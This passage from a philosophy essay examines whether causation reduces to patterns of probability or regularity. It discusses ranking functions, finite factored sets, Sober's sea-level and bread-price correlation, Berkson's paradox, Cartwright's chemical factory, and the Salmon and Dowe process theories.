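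rank(B | A) = rank(A and B) − rank(A)

Two variables are independent if learning the value of one never changes the ranks of the other's values. Spohn can then define direct causes as before, using conditional ranks instead of conditional probabilities.

Suppose someone gives rank 5 to a signal that doesn't match the lever and adds 1 for a train that disobeys the signal. A lever at "stop" with a green signal then has rank 5 if the train passes and rank 6 if it stops. Given that lever and signal, passing has rank 0 and stopping has rank 1. If the signal is red, these two ranks are swapped. So the train depends on the signal even when the lever is fixed, but not on the lever when the signal is fixed, and the definition correctly makes the signal the direct cause. Probabilities could not give this result because a lever at "stop" with a green signal had probability zero, so we could not condition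 on it.

It is hard to say what makes these ranks correct. If the signal always matches the lever, nobody has observed what trains do when the two differ. Someone who thought the lever worked the brakes would reverse the ranks for that case, and no actual event would prove them wrong. Ranks can therefore represent the difference between two causal beliefs without showing that this difference consists in a pattern of actual events.

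### Regularities and equations

Regularity theories use only the combinations of events that occur, not probabilities or beliefs. Michael Baumgartner has developed a modern version from an idea of J. L. Mackie's. Roughly, a cause is an indispensable part of a condition that is sufficient for the effect. That condition belongs to a list of alternatives, none of them redundant, and at least one of them is present whenever the effect occurs.

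Suppose an alarm sounds if and only if there is smoke or a burglar. The alarm is then a function of the other two variables. Smoke is not a function of the alarm and the burglar, because when the alarm sounds and there is a burglar, there may or may not be smoke. This asymmetry gives a causal direction in a deterministic system without any frequencies.

The coins and the bell have no such asymmetry, because any two of the three variables determine the third. Biasing the coins would not help a regularity theorist, since it changes only how often each combination occurs. The lever and the signal also determine each other. So regularities can indicate a direction when several combinations of causes produce the same effect, but not when we can infer each cause from the effect and the other causes.

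Another approach starts from equations. Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, considers a bathtub in which the water has reached a steady level:

outflow = inflow

outflow = drain area × √pressure

pressure = gravity × depth

The economist Herbert Simon's method of causal ordering treats inflow, drain area and gravity as set from outside the system. It solves the first equation for outflow, then the second for pressure, then the third for depth, and treats the order of solution as the causal order. Mooij combines the method with a version of D-separation.

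But the order depends on how we divide the system into equations. If we replace outflow with inflow in the second equation, the solutions stay the same, but outflow no longer comes before pressure. Mooij treats each equation as an independent mechanism, which we can't establish from the solutions alone.

### Finite factored sets

Pearl's methods begin with a list of variables. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant wanted to begin with only a set of possible outcomes and their probabilities, and to consider every variable definable on those outcomes. Many of these variables are functions of one another, so ordinary causal graphs are unsuitable. Garrabrant's *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) replaces the graph with a factorisation.

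A variable divides the outcomes into groups, one for each of its values. A factorisation is a set of variables, called factors, such that choosing one value for each factor always picks out exactly one outcome. Each factor must have at least two values. Two bits have four possible outcomes: 00, 01, 10 and 11. There are four ways to factorise them:

- a single factor with four values, one for each outcome
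- the first bit and the second bit
- the first bit and whether the bits are equal
- the second bit and whether the bits are equal

The last three correspond to the three graphs for the coins and the bell. In each, two variables are basic and the third is a function of them. The number of factorisations grows quickly, and a set of twelve outcomes has more than 13 million.

Three definitions do the work:

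- The history of a variable X, written H(X), is the smallest set of factors that determines X.
- X and Y are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common.
- X is before Y if every factor in H(X) is also in H(Y), and strictly before Y if H(Y) contains at least one further factor.

Garrabrant also defines orthogonality given a third variable. He proves that two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent of one another. The same result holds when both orthogonality and independence are conditional on a third variable.

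His simplest example uses two bits. Let X be the first bit, Y the second, and V whether they are equal. Suppose that X is orthogonal to V, and that V is not constant. Any two of the three variables determine the third, so every factor in the history of X must be in the history of Y or of V:

H(X) ⊆ H(Y) ∪ H(V)

Since X and V are orthogonal, none of these factors is in H(V). They must all be in H(Y):

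H(X) ⊆ H(Y)

The same argument with X and V swapped shows that H(V) ⊆ H(Y). V is not constant, so its history contains at least one factor, and that factor is in H(Y) but not in H(X). The first bit is therefore strictly before the second. This holds even if the real factors are hidden, because Garrabrant allows the outcomes to be a function of a larger factored set.

A noisy telephone line is a case of this kind. Suppose that 60% of the bits sent are 1s, and that 80% of bits arrive unchanged, whether they are 0s or 1s. The sent and received bits are correlated, and the graph in which the sent bit causes the received bit is Markov equivalent to the graph with the arrow reversed. But whether a bit arrives unchanged is independent of the bit sent and depends on the bit received, since 86% of received 1s are correct and only 73% of received 0s are. The sent bit therefore comes first in the causal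 order. The additive noise method uses much the same reasoning, with the transmission error as the noise.

### What the factors add and assume

Garrabrant shows that X is before Y exactly when everything orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X. This closely resembles a definition that Papineau adapted from Hausman and later gave up. It required everything correlated with a cause to be correlated with its effect too, and it had problems with missing sources of variation and cancelling influences. Garrabrant avoids the first problem because the factors count as variables, and the second because coincidental independence does not count as orthogonality.

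His approach may also help reductionists say, without mentioning causes, which quantities are natural. In an example adapted from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, Garrabrant imagines a symbol that is either 0 or 1 and, independently, either blue or green. We could instead describe it as "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1. If number and colour are orthogonal, each is strictly before bleenness, which makes them the more basic concepts.

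Garrabrant and colleagues later restated the theory as factored space models. They show how to turn any causal graph into such a model, with a separate factor for each variable's value under each combination of its direct causes' values. D-separation then becomes orthogonality, and a variable's causal ancestors are strictly before it. The models can also represent cases that no faithful graph can, such as a set of measurements, their average, and a third quantity that depends only on the average.

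When we apply the construction to the railway, the factors are the lever, what the driver would do at red, and what the driver would do at green. Given the lever, the signal is constant and has an empty history, so it is orthogonal to the train. Given the signal, the same is true of the lever. The model represents both independencies correctly. But the lever and the signal have the same history, so neither is strictly before the other, and the model doesn't show which one the driver responds to.

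The theory also doesn't determine which of the three graphs is right for the fair coins. If all three pairs were orthogonal, the bell would be orthogonal to both coins together. Since the coins determine the bell, it would then be orthogonal to itself, which is possible only for a constant. So at least one of the three independencies must be a coincidence, but the theory doesn't identify which.

Garrabrant's main results cover only finite sets of outcomes, and he expects the central theorem to fail with infinitely many factors. In 2021 he didn't know whether any procedure could always decide if a given order follows from a given list of orthogonal variables.

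A more serious problem for a reduction is the step from independence to orthogonality. A device could produce the second bit first, setting it to 1 with probability 0.56. It would then set the first bit to 1 with probability 6/7 if the second is 1, and 3/11 if it is 0. Each of the four combinations is exactly as likely as it is on the telephone line, so whether the bits are equal is again independent of the first bit. Anyone who treats this independence as orthogonality will wrongly conclude that the first bit was produced first.

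Garrabrant and colleagues would say that the independence in the device is not structural, because it would disappear if the device's probabilities changed slightly. The independence on the telephone line would survive a change in how often people send 1s or how often errors occur. But a reductionist who uses this distinction relies on what the probabilities would be under other settings, and the actual probabilities of the two bits are the same in both cases.

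## Venetian sea levels and British bread prices: correlation without a causal link

Cancelling paths and fair coins hide causes from the probabilities. The opposite can also happen, when two variables correlate although no causal link lies behind the correlation. The Markov condition rules this out, since it implies that two variables are independent if neither causes the other and they share no cause. The philosopher Elliott Sober proposed a counterexample in 1987 and defended it in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices* (2001). The sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain have both risen for two centuries, each for reasons of its own. Sober illustrates this with eight years of figures:

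| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venetian sea level | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 |
| British bread price | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 |

Both quantities are above average in the last four years and below average in the first four. In a year picked at random, the sea level and the bread price each have a 1/2 chance of being high. The chance that both are high is also 1/2, but it would be 1/4 if they were independent. The correlation coefficient for the two rows is 0.99. Yet nobody thinks that the sea makes bread more expensive, or that some third factor explains both. Spirtes and colleagues allow that the industrial revolution may have affected both, but not enough to explain so strong a correlation.

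A longer record would make matters worse. Suppose that each series rises by 1 a year, plus independent noise with variance 1. For a year picked at random from T years, the correlation is

(T² − 1) / (T² + 11)

This is 0.84 for eight years and above 0.99 for a hundred.

### A population for each date

Spirtes and colleagues reply that the data mix several populations, one for each date. In 1903, the statistician Udny Yule described how mixing populations can create a correlation. Suppose that half of fathers and half of sons have some trait, that only 10% of mothers and 10% of daughters have it, and that nobody inherits it. Parent and child both have the trait in 25% of father–son pairs and 1% of mother–daughter pairs, as expected if they are independent. If we pool equal numbers of each kind of pair, both have it in 13% of pairs. But 30% of parents and 30% of children have the trait, so independence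 would give 9%. The trait now looks hereditary, because 43% of children whose parent has the trait have it too, compared with 30% of all children.

The earlier formula for the correlation produced by a common cause also applies here, with population membership in place of the cause. For Yule's figures it gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.04, the gap between 13% and 9%. Membership here depends on sex, which Spirtes and colleagues regard as an ordinary common cause missing from the pooled record.

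Such omissions can mislead researchers. Psychologists may find that two test scores correlate among people with Broca's aphasia, a language disorder, and infer that both tests draw on one damaged capacity. Spirtes and colleagues point out that the scores may correlate because the sample combines people with different kinds of brain damage. But some mixing is harmless. They prove that if a linear system's coefficients vary from person to person, independently of each other and of everything else, the same partial correlations are zero as would be if everyone had the average coefficients.

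In Sober's case the date has the same role as sex in Yule's. San Pedro's reassessment, also called *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, shows that the date screens off the correlation. Both quantities are certain to be high in later-than-average years and low in earlier ones, so they are independent within each group. But San Pedro admits having no idea how "later than average" could be a cause. Spirtes and colleagues say that mixing populations leaves the Markov condition intact when whatever sorts things into them is "rightly regarded as a common cause". That requirement is itself causal, and the date seems not to meet it.

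Sober agrees that the data are a mixture. He thinks this explains the correlation, and therefore concludes that the common cause principle is false. He also uses the biologists' distinction between homology (resemblance inherited from a common ancestor) and homoplasy (resemblance that evolved separately) to reject a weaker principle suggested in one of the replies.

Looking for a better screening-off event does not help, because we can always construct one mathematically. Gábor Hofer-Szabó, Miklós Rédei and László Szabó proved in 1999 that we can enlarge any classical probability space so that each of a finite set of correlations has an event meeting Reichenbach's conditions for a common cause. The proof does not show that this event causes anything. Hofer-Szabó, in *The Common Cause Principle*, suggests that the common cause in Sober's case is the act of picking a year at random. This is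 right if the variables are the two numbers that someone reads from the table, since the pick determines both, but picking a year does not affect how high the sea was that year.

### Removing the trend

The economist Kevin Hoover denies that the two quantities are correlated in the relevant sense. As San Pedro summarises the argument, association is a property of a sample, whereas correlation is a property of the probabilities we use to model it, and only correlation calls for a causal explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) explains the difference with an urn. We can estimate the proportion of black balls by drawing repeatedly, because one draw does not affect the chances for the next. But this year's sea level is a good guide to next year's, and high levels become more likely over time, which makes the series what statisticians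 call nonstationary. The frequency of high levels over eight years therefore does not estimate any fixed probability.

Hoover's reply suggests that the correlation should largely disappear once we remove the trends. If we subtract the best-fitting straight line from each of Sober's series, the correlation drops from 0.99 to 0.63. If we instead take the change from each year to the next, it drops to 0.47:

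| Change between years | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 | 6–7 | 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bread price | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The remaining correlation of 0.47 is weak evidence of anything. It comes entirely from the one year in which the sea rose by 3 instead of 1, when the price happened to rise by 4. The price rose by 4 in three of the seven intervals, so the chance of this match was 3/7. With so few years, even a correlation of 0.63 between the deviations from the straight lines would arise by chance about one time in eight.

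A year picked at random does have fixed probabilities for its sea level and bread price, and repeated picks are as independent as draws from an urn. San Pedro sees no reason why a single probability space could not contain both quantities, and the philosopher Daniel Steel also considers the correlation genuine. So Hoover needs a reason to count the probabilities of the processes that change the sea level and the bread price, but ignore those of the random pick.

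Dependence between successive years is a poor reason to exclude the Venetian case because, according to the encyclopedia, it would also exclude many of the cases that support the common cause principle. Reichenbach's example was a theatre troupe whose leading actors tend to fall ill together because they share tainted meals. An actor who is ill tonight is more likely to be ill tomorrow, so the troupe's health is also a time series.

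The encyclopedia's older entry, also called *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, gives a better version of the principle, applying it to the chances of moving from earlier values to later ones. Given last year's bread price, this year's price is independent of this year's sea level. This version also handles the actors' case, because we can condition on their health the day before. Spohn's definition of direct causes gives a similar result, since each of his variables has a date. His variables can include the sea level in year 5, but not the sea level in whichever year we pick.

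These versions define which correlations count without using causal words, relying instead on time order and either chances or an ideal observer's probabilities. They therefore support the weaker thesis that causation reduces to conditional independence plus time order.

Removing trends can also remove evidence of real causes. Johansen (2010), in *The analysis of nonstationary time series using regression, correlation and cointegration*, applies such methods to annual mean temperature and sea level, where a causal link is much more plausible than in Sober's case. If temperature rose in a straight line and made sea level do the same, subtracting the trends would leave nothing to correlate, just as it would for two unrelated quantities that rose in straight lines. Cointegration is a subtler method that tests whether some fixed combination of two drifting series stays stable. It helps when the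 drifts are irregular, because unrelated series do not keep drifting together, but two straight lines always have a stable combination, whether or not anything connects them.

### A law about years

Papineau first considers defending probabilistic theories on the ground that the correlation generalises over successive years, which are related in space and time. This defence seems too broad, since the people in an epidemiological study are often neighbours, and so are related in space too.

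Papineau's own theory, on which causation consists in laws with independent noise terms, gives a more precise answer. The correlation is between a year's bread price and its sea level, but no law connects the two. The equations relate each year's price to the previous year's price, and each year's sea level to the previous year's sea level. If all the noise terms are independent, the price and sea level in any given year have no common ancestor, so the theory implies no causal link between them.

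Features of the same year can still be causally linked, since a bad harvest may raise the price of bread within the year. So the question is whether a law connects them. In Sober's table, bread is expensive when and only when the sea is high, and a reductionist must explain why this regularity is not a law. The obvious answer is that it would break down if either trend stopped. That answer avoids causal terms as long as the underlying account of laws does, which was also the condition for Papineau's reply about the weather stations.

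### Patients in a hospital

Another way to get a correlation without a causal link is to select cases by a common effect. Imagine a town of 10,000 people, in which 10% have asthma and 10% have gallstones, independently of each other. Either disease makes a stay in hospital more likely:

| | In the town | Share admitted | In hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both diseases | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Asthma only | 900 | 20% | 180 |
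| Gallstones only | 900 | 20% | 180 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 1% | 81 |

In the town, 10% of people have gallstones whether or not they have asthma. In the hospital, 40 of the 220 patients with asthma have gallstones (18%), compared with 180 of the 261 without asthma (69%). A doctor who saw only the hospital's patients might conclude that asthma protects against gallstones.

This is the collider effect again, also known as Berkson's paradox, although Glymour traces it to Sewall Wright in 1918. According to Glymour, Reichenbach ran into the problem and added a "No Fatalism" principle, which forbids explaining an association by its effects. A definition of cause and effect in terms of correlations cannot use this principle, because the principle already relies on the notion of an effect.

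Papineau suggests that a reductionist could add the collider to the variables. In our example, we would record admission as a variable and study the whole town, where the two diseases are independent. This requires no causal words. Papineau's own theory also excludes the correlation among patients, because selecting them makes the noise terms for the two diseases dependent. But we can write equations with independent noise for any two variables, so we can write different equations for the patients in which asthma lowers the chance of gallstones. This answer too therefore relies on an account of which equations are laws.

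### When to widen a population and when to divide it

We get the right answer in the hospital case by widening the population and in Yule's case by dividing it, but neither works as a general policy. A reductionist who always widened the population would have to accept Yule's illusory inheritance as real. One who divided it whenever this removed a correlation would have to reject the link between smoking and cancer, which disappears if we sort people by the tar in their lungs. The usual advice is to hold common causes fixed but not common effects, but a reduction can't use that advice as worded because it already relies on the notion of cause.

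It is also not always obvious that a population has been selected. Papineau gives the example of anxiety, weight and hypertension among British adults with no long-term illness. Both anxiety and excess weight may well lead to long-term illness. If they do, leaving out ill people could make anxiety and weight correlate even though they are independent among adults in general.

A better rule is to add the variable that defines the population and use the independencies to check whether it is a collider. In Yule's case, the trait in parents correlates with the trait in children, but the two are independent given sex, so sex is not a collider. In the hospital case, the diseases are independent in the town but dependent given admission, so admission is a collider. A reductionist can therefore distinguish pooling from selection without using causal terms, at least when the wider population exists.

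But the same rule gives the wrong answer for the date in Sober's example. The sea level and the bread price correlate but are independent given the date, so the date fits the same pattern as sex. If causal structure is only such patterns, the date is either a common cause of the sea level and the bread price or a link in a causal chain between them. Under the definition that Papineau adapted from Hausman, the date also appears to be a cause of the sea level, because other quantities that rise with the date correlate with the sea level, while storms correlate with the sea level but not with the date.

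A reductionist might say that the date stands in for everything that had happened by then. But the sea and the British economy have separate histories. If we replace the date with these two histories, they also correlate across the years, again without a common cause.

Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, finds problems both with attempts to explain away Sober's example and with attempts to show that it makes no practical difference. Reiss recasts the common cause principle as a fallible rule about evidence. Researchers can use such a rule by checking whether two series merely share a trend before they look for a common cause, but a reductionist needs a principle without exceptions. The most promising candidate is still the principle about the chances of moving from one year's value to the next.

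## The chemical factory and the colliding balls: by-products and process theories

The date screens off Venetian sea levels from British bread prices, although it seems to cause neither. Nancy Cartwright's 1993 example of a chemical factory presents the reverse problem, a common cause that doesn't screen off its effects from each other.

The factory makes a chemical by a process that succeeds 80% of the time. Whenever it yields the chemical, it also yields a pollutant, and it never yields one without the other. The two substances go into separate tanks, and neither causes the other. Write F for running the process, C for the chemical and W for the pollutant:

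P(C | F) = 0.8

P(W | F) = 0.8

P(C and W | F) = 0.8

If the process screened off its products from each other, the probability of getting both would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and 16% of runs would yield the chemical without the pollutant.

Wesley Salmon had described causes of this kind in 1978 and called them interactive forks, to distinguish them from Reichenbach's conjunctive forks. In one of his examples, the balls on a pool table lie so that the eight ball drops into one corner pocket if and only if the cue ball drops into another. A novice has an even chance of sinking the eight ball. Given the shot, each ball therefore drops with probability 1/2, and so do both together, although screening off would require 1/4. Gillies and Sudbury (2012), in *Should Causal Models always be Markovian?*, discuss another of Salmon's examples, in which a photon collides with an electron that is almost at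 rest. The two share the energy of the collision:

E = E₁ + E₂

Even when we know E, learning the electron's energy tells us the photon's.

### Looking for a finer description

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines reply that the description of the cause is too coarse. They said the same about the unreliable television switch, and Spohn accepted that reply. "The shot" covers many speeds and angles. Given the exact speed and angle, each ball is certain to drop or certain not to, so learning what happened to one gives no further information about the other. Pearl relies on a similar reply. According to Gillies and Sudbury, he thinks hidden variables can explain all such correlations outside quantum mechanics, and that an exception among everyday objects would be "a scientific miracle".

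This seems right about pool balls. But it assumes that a finer description exists, and for the factory that description would have to be of a special kind. Since the chemical and the pollutant always occur together, any further description gives them the same probability, p, and gives the pair that probability too. Screening off then requires

p = p × p

Only 0 and 1 satisfy this equation. So a description that screens off the products has to determine whether they appear at all.

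This doesn't require the whole world to be deterministic. Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, suggest that running the factory might start a reaction 80% of the time, and that the reaction, once started, always yields both products. Chance would then operate before the fork, and the reaction would screen off the products from each other. Cartwright answered that her example includes no such intermediate event. Her opponents, including Glymour in *Rabbit Hunting*, doubt that real factories work as she describes.

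That doubt is reasonable for real factories. A chemist whose process failed one time in five would check the temperature and look for impurities. But the reductive thesis has to hold in every possible case, and the factory as described seems possible unless we rule out chance at the fork in advance. There may also be real examples. An unstable molecule can break into two atoms, which fly apart in opposite directions because momentum is conserved. If the direction is pure chance, the state of the molecule doesn't screen off one atom's path from the other's. The most serious candidates involve quantum entanglement, the subject of the next section.

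If no finer description exists, Spohn's definition of direct causes gives the wrong answer. Suppose the pollutant reaches its tank a minute after the chemical. The chemical then counts as the pollutant's direct cause, because once we know whether the chemical is there, we learn nothing more about the pollutant from knowing whether the factory ran. But if someone brought the chemical in by lorry, no pollutant would appear.

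A reductionist can do better by using other variables. Suppose lorries sometimes deliver the chemical, and a neighbouring plant sometimes leaks the pollutant into its tank, each independently of everything else. Deliveries then correlate with the chemical but not the pollutant, and leaks with the pollutant but not the chemical. By the definition that Papineau adapted from Hausman and later gave up, neither product causes the other, and the factory causes both, which is correct. So a failure of the Markov condition doesn't automatically defeat a reduction, because the pattern of dependence may still match the causal facts. But the same pattern would appear if a hidden impurity determined whether each run succeeded. The reductionist has to say that the two cases differ only in whether that further variable exists.

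In *Interactive Causes* (2017), Gerhard Schurz proposes weakening the Markov condition so that an interactive cause screens off its effects from one another when it is absent but need not do so when it is present. This accommodates the factory but does not explain the remaining correlation. Some philosophers attribute that correlation to a non-causal relation, such as a conservation law or the composition of the substance that the factory splits. A reductionist who agrees must then explain, without mentioning causes, which dependencies are causal.

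In Cartwright's example, a shopper divides $10 between meat and vegetables, so she spends n dollars on meat if and only if she spends 10 − n on vegetables. The two amounts depend on each other because they must add up to $10. Nobody could set both at $7 without changing the budget, so we might doubt that they are separate effects. The chemical and the pollutant, by contrast, are in different tanks, and either tank can be emptied or filled without affecting the other.

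### Several causes of heart disease

Gillies and Sudbury look for violations of the Markov condition that don't involve a common cause. Smoking and fast food both cause heart disease:

smoking → heart disease ← fast food

If this is the whole graph, the Markov condition implies that smoking and eating fast food are independent, but they correlate. We could restore the condition by adding an arrow between the two habits, or a hidden common cause. Gillies and Sudbury object that the added arrow or cause may have no support in the data. They prefer a simpler model that violates the condition, if it still yields the advice cardiologists need. They connect the model with probabilities by holding the other causes in it fixed, so smoking should raise the risk of heart disease both among people who eat fast food and among people who don't.

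They also describe a program that recognises the open channel of the colon in endoscope images. The channel appears as a dark region, and the program measured its size, average brightness and variation in brightness. The Markov condition implied that these measurements would be independent given the region, but the two brightness measurements were strongly correlated because of a mathematical relation between them. When the researchers dropped the variation in brightness, the program became faster and more accurate.

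These are good reasons to test the Markov condition instead of assuming it. But its defenders claim only that it holds for causally sufficient sets of variables. If stress or low income leads people both to smoke and to eat fast food, the heart-disease model fails the condition for the ordinary reason that it leaves out a common cause. The factory is a harder case because Cartwright stipulates that nothing is missing.

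### Manipulating one thing at a time

Hausman and Woodward also have a general argument for the Markov condition. They claim that it is implicit in the idea that we can use causes to manipulate their effects. In outline, the argument has three premises:

- If two variables correlate, either one causes the other or they have a common cause.
- We can intervene on one variable without disturbing the mechanisms that produce the others. This is modularity. It implies that if X does not cause Y, intervening on X leaves the probability of Y unchanged.
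- Once we hold the direct causes of X fixed, whatever still makes X vary affects other variables only through X.

The remaining variation in X then works like a series of small interventions. By modularity, these make a difference to Y only if X causes Y. So if X does not cause Y, the two are independent given the direct causes of X.

In the factory, the chemical still varies from run to run while the process is operating. If the source of this variation affected only the chemical, it would amount to an intervention on the chemical. Since the pollutant varies with the chemical, the chemical would then have to cause the pollutant. The chemical does not cause the pollutant, so the source must affect both products, and Cartwright has left out a common cause. She replies that the variation has no source, because the process itself produces both substances or neither by chance.

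Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, also argues that many causal systems are not modular. She takes modularity to require that each effect have its own cause, one that affects the rest of the system only through that effect. In a toaster, the movement of a lever breaks a circuit and moves the rack. The rack is bolted to the lever, so nothing in a working toaster moves the rack alone. Modularity also seems to rule out a bomb that nobody can defuse. If the casing is sealed so that no one can affect one part of the mechanism without affecting every other part, a defender of modularity must deny either that the bomb is possible or that its parts cause one another to move.

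Woodward requires only that an intervention be possible, and we could unbolt the rack. Cartwright would say that unbolting it changes which causal laws apply, so we would be learning about a different machine. This is a fair objection to the claim that every working system already contains a separate cause for each effect. It is less convincing against the claim that some possible change would separate the effects, though she sees no reason to assume that the right change is always possible.

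*From metaphysics to method* (Cartwright 2006) raises three further objections. Cartwright says that the proof is invalid, that its premise is that a relation is causal if it passes a certain test, not that causes can be used to manipulate their effects, and that we can test causal claims without the Markov condition. Her earlier paper shows how to do this in systems with linear equations. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points and prevents five headaches a year, and we already know that it prevents two of them by another route. The fall in blood pressure must then prevent the other three. A simpler experiment would use a drug that has no other route to headaches, but knowing that the effect by other routes is zero takes background knowledge just as knowing that it is two does.

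Daniel Steel also found the proof invalid. In a 2006 paper he argued that its conclusion is weaker than the Markov condition because it considers variables only in pairs. The Japanese paper *ベイジアンネットワーク、共通原因、そして因果的マルコフ条件*, on Bayesian networks and common causes, places one of his objections at the step where Hausman and Woodward equate their conclusion with the full condition. To see the difference, suppose three lamps have no causal connections but follow the same probabilities as the two fair coins and the bell. Every pair of lamps is then independent, as the weaker conclusion requires, but the full condition fails because any two lamps determine the third.

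Steel also objects that modularity describes a system after an intervention has cut a variable off from its usual causes, whereas the Markov condition describes the system when nobody interferes. If we fill the chemical's tank from a lorry, the chance of finding the pollutant stays the same, as modularity requires if the chemical doesn't cause the pollutant. But when we leave the factory alone, the two products remain correlated given the process. We therefore need a further premise to get from what happens after an intervention to what happens without one.

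In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), Hausman and Woodward acknowledge gaps in their original argument and reconstruct it. In *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004), they link the two situations by appealing to what people expect. If causes are means of manipulation, they argue, we don't expect correlations to arise spontaneously, and we expect dependencies with and without interventions to be connected. Most people probably share these expectations, but they don't show that the factory is impossible.

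The argument still supports the conditional claim that if each variable has its own independent source of variation, then we can manipulate variables one at a time, and the Markov condition holds. This is close to Pearl's theorem about independent noise terms, and Steel doubts that a repaired version of the argument adds much insight. The argument would be of limited use to a reductionist anyway, because it explains patterns of independence by what happens when we manipulate causes, whereas a reductionist has to explain causation by patterns of independence.

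### Salmon's marks

For Salmon, interactive forks were part of a theory that locates causation in the physical processes connecting events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes* describes the main task of such theories as distinguishing causal processes, such as a billiard ball rolling across a table, from pseudo-processes, such as a moving shadow. Bertrand Russell proposed in 1948 that a causal process keeps its qualities or structure constant, or changes them only gradually. But, as Kistler explains, a spot of light can do that too. The spot from a rotating projector moves smoothly across a distant wall, and may even move faster than light, but the spot at one place doesn't produce the spot at the next.

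Salmon's 1984 theory uses marks, which are local changes to a process. In simplified form, it says:

- A causal process is one that can transmit a mark. If a single local interaction changes it at one point, the change persists at later points without further interactions.
- A causal interaction occurs when two processes meet, each changes, and both changes persist, although neither process would have changed if they had not met.

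If someone scratches a billiard ball, the scratch travels with it. If someone puts a red filter in front of one part of the wall, the moving spot of light turns red there and is white again as soon as it moves on. So the ball is a causal process and the moving spot is not. The projector's beam is also a causal process, because a filter placed in it colours the light from there to the wall.

Cartwright suggested a case in which someone fits a red lens to the projector just before the spot reaches the filter on the wall. The spot turns red at the filter and stays red afterwards, so it seems to have transmitted a mark. Salmon answered that a process transmits a mark only if it would have stayed the same without the marking interaction. The spot fails this test because the lens would have turned it red even without the filter.

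This is why Spohn objects that Salmon's theory relies on counterfactuals. Salmon wanted causation to consist in what actually happens. He replied that experiments can test the counterfactuals, since we can mark some processes, leave similar ones alone and compare them. But this comparison uses interventions and frequencies, so it doesn't show that a process's causal character is intrinsic to it. Froeyman argues in *The Ontology of Causal Process Theories* that the mark theory collapses into a counterfactual theory of causation.

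The definitions also seem circular, because a mark is a change that a causal interaction introduces, and an interaction is causal if it introduces marks. Another problem is that some pseudo-processes carry marks for a while. Kistler reports Philip Kitcher's example, in which a passenger holds a flag out of a car window and the car's shadow keeps the shape of the flag as it moves along a wall.

### Dowe's conserved quantities

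Phil Dowe's theory does without marks. A conserved quantity is one whose total stays the same in a closed system according to the laws of physics, such as energy, momentum or electric charge. An object's world line is its path through space and time. Dowe's definitions are:

- A causal process is the world line of an object that possesses a conserved quantity.
- A causal interaction is an intersection of world lines in which the objects exchange a conserved quantity.

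When one billiard ball hits another, each ball is a causal process before and after the collision, because each has energy. The collision is an interaction because momentum passes from one ball to the other. The theory therefore counts the collision as causal even in a world containing only the two balls, whereas Papineau's theory implies that nothing in that world causes anything.

Salmon (1994), in *Causality Without Counterfactuals*, adopted a modified version of Dowe's proposal. He required a causal process to transmit a quantity, whereas Dowe requires an object only to possess it. Salmon thought that Dowe's definition counted the spot of light as a causal process, because the lit patch of wall has energy at every moment. His own version excludes it because the projector supplies the energy at each place anew. Dowe defended his theory against Salmon in *Causality and Conserved Quantities*.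 He excludes the spot by denying that it is a single object, since it consists of one patch of wall after another. This requires a non-causal account of what makes something the same object over time.

Process theories can accommodate interactive forks. If two balls share a fixed total momentum, we can infer something about where one went from where the other went, and conservation of momentum explains why. The definition of a causal interaction doesn't require the collision to screen off its effects from each other. Process theorists can also accept the factory example without changing it, as long as suitable processes lead from the reaction to both tanks.

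### One smoker's cancer

Dowe's definitions mention only particular objects and what happens where they meet. Whether one event caused another then depends on the processes between them, not on what happens to similar objects elsewhere. So process theories seem well suited to single cases, about which statistics may provide very little information.

Gillies and Sudbury cite a study by Richard Doll and Richard Peto of 34,440 male British doctors over 20 years. Each year lung cancer killed 104 of every 100,000 smokers and 10 of every 100,000 non-smokers, after adjustment for age. If the two groups are otherwise alike, smoking accounts for the difference of 94 deaths. But we can't tell from the figures which of the 104 smokers would have lived if they hadn't smoked. Smoking might also have contributed to the other ten smokers' deaths, even if something else would have caused their cancers anyway.

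Jane Doe, from the earlier example, smoked and was exposed to asbestos. A process theorist would trace what happened in her lungs. Perhaps a molecule from tobacco smoke bound to the DNA of one cell, the cell copied the damage when it divided, and its descendants became the tumour. If so, her smoking caused her cancer, however common or rare such cases are. If the damage came from an asbestos fibre and the smoke never affected those cells, her smoking did not cause the cancer.

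The process can determine what caused an effect even when the cause makes the effect less likely. Kistler gives an example from radioactive decay. A nucleus of francium-223 can become either radium-223 or astatine-219, and each of these can turn into radon-219, though astatine is less likely to do so. If a particular nucleus became astatine and then radon, the decay of the astatine caused the radon, even though radon would have been more likely if the nucleus had become radium.

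In Jane Doe's case, however, conserved quantities alone don't tell us what caused the cancer. Smoke particles and asbestos fibres reached her lungs and exchanged energy and momentum with her cells, but so did the air she breathed. By this theory, there are causal processes everywhere in her body, and we still need to know which of them mattered to the cancer. We pick out the damage to DNA because cells with such damage are more likely to become cancerous, and we know this from comparing many cells and many people.

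### Missing processes and irrelevant ones

Christopher Hitchcock made the same point about billiards. Suppose a player puts blue chalk on the cue, and some of it rubs off on the cue ball and then on the eight ball. The chalk is carried through the same processes and collisions as the momentum, but only the momentum explains why the eight ball dropped into the pocket. Knowing which processes connect two events is therefore not enough to tell which properties of those processes made a difference to the outcome.

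Kistler suggests two replies to the charge that process theories find too many causes. The surplus causal claims may be true but not worth mentioning, or we can select the relevant process by asking which property of the effect we want to explain. The second reply is better, but choosing the process responsible for a property seems to require facts about what that property depends on.

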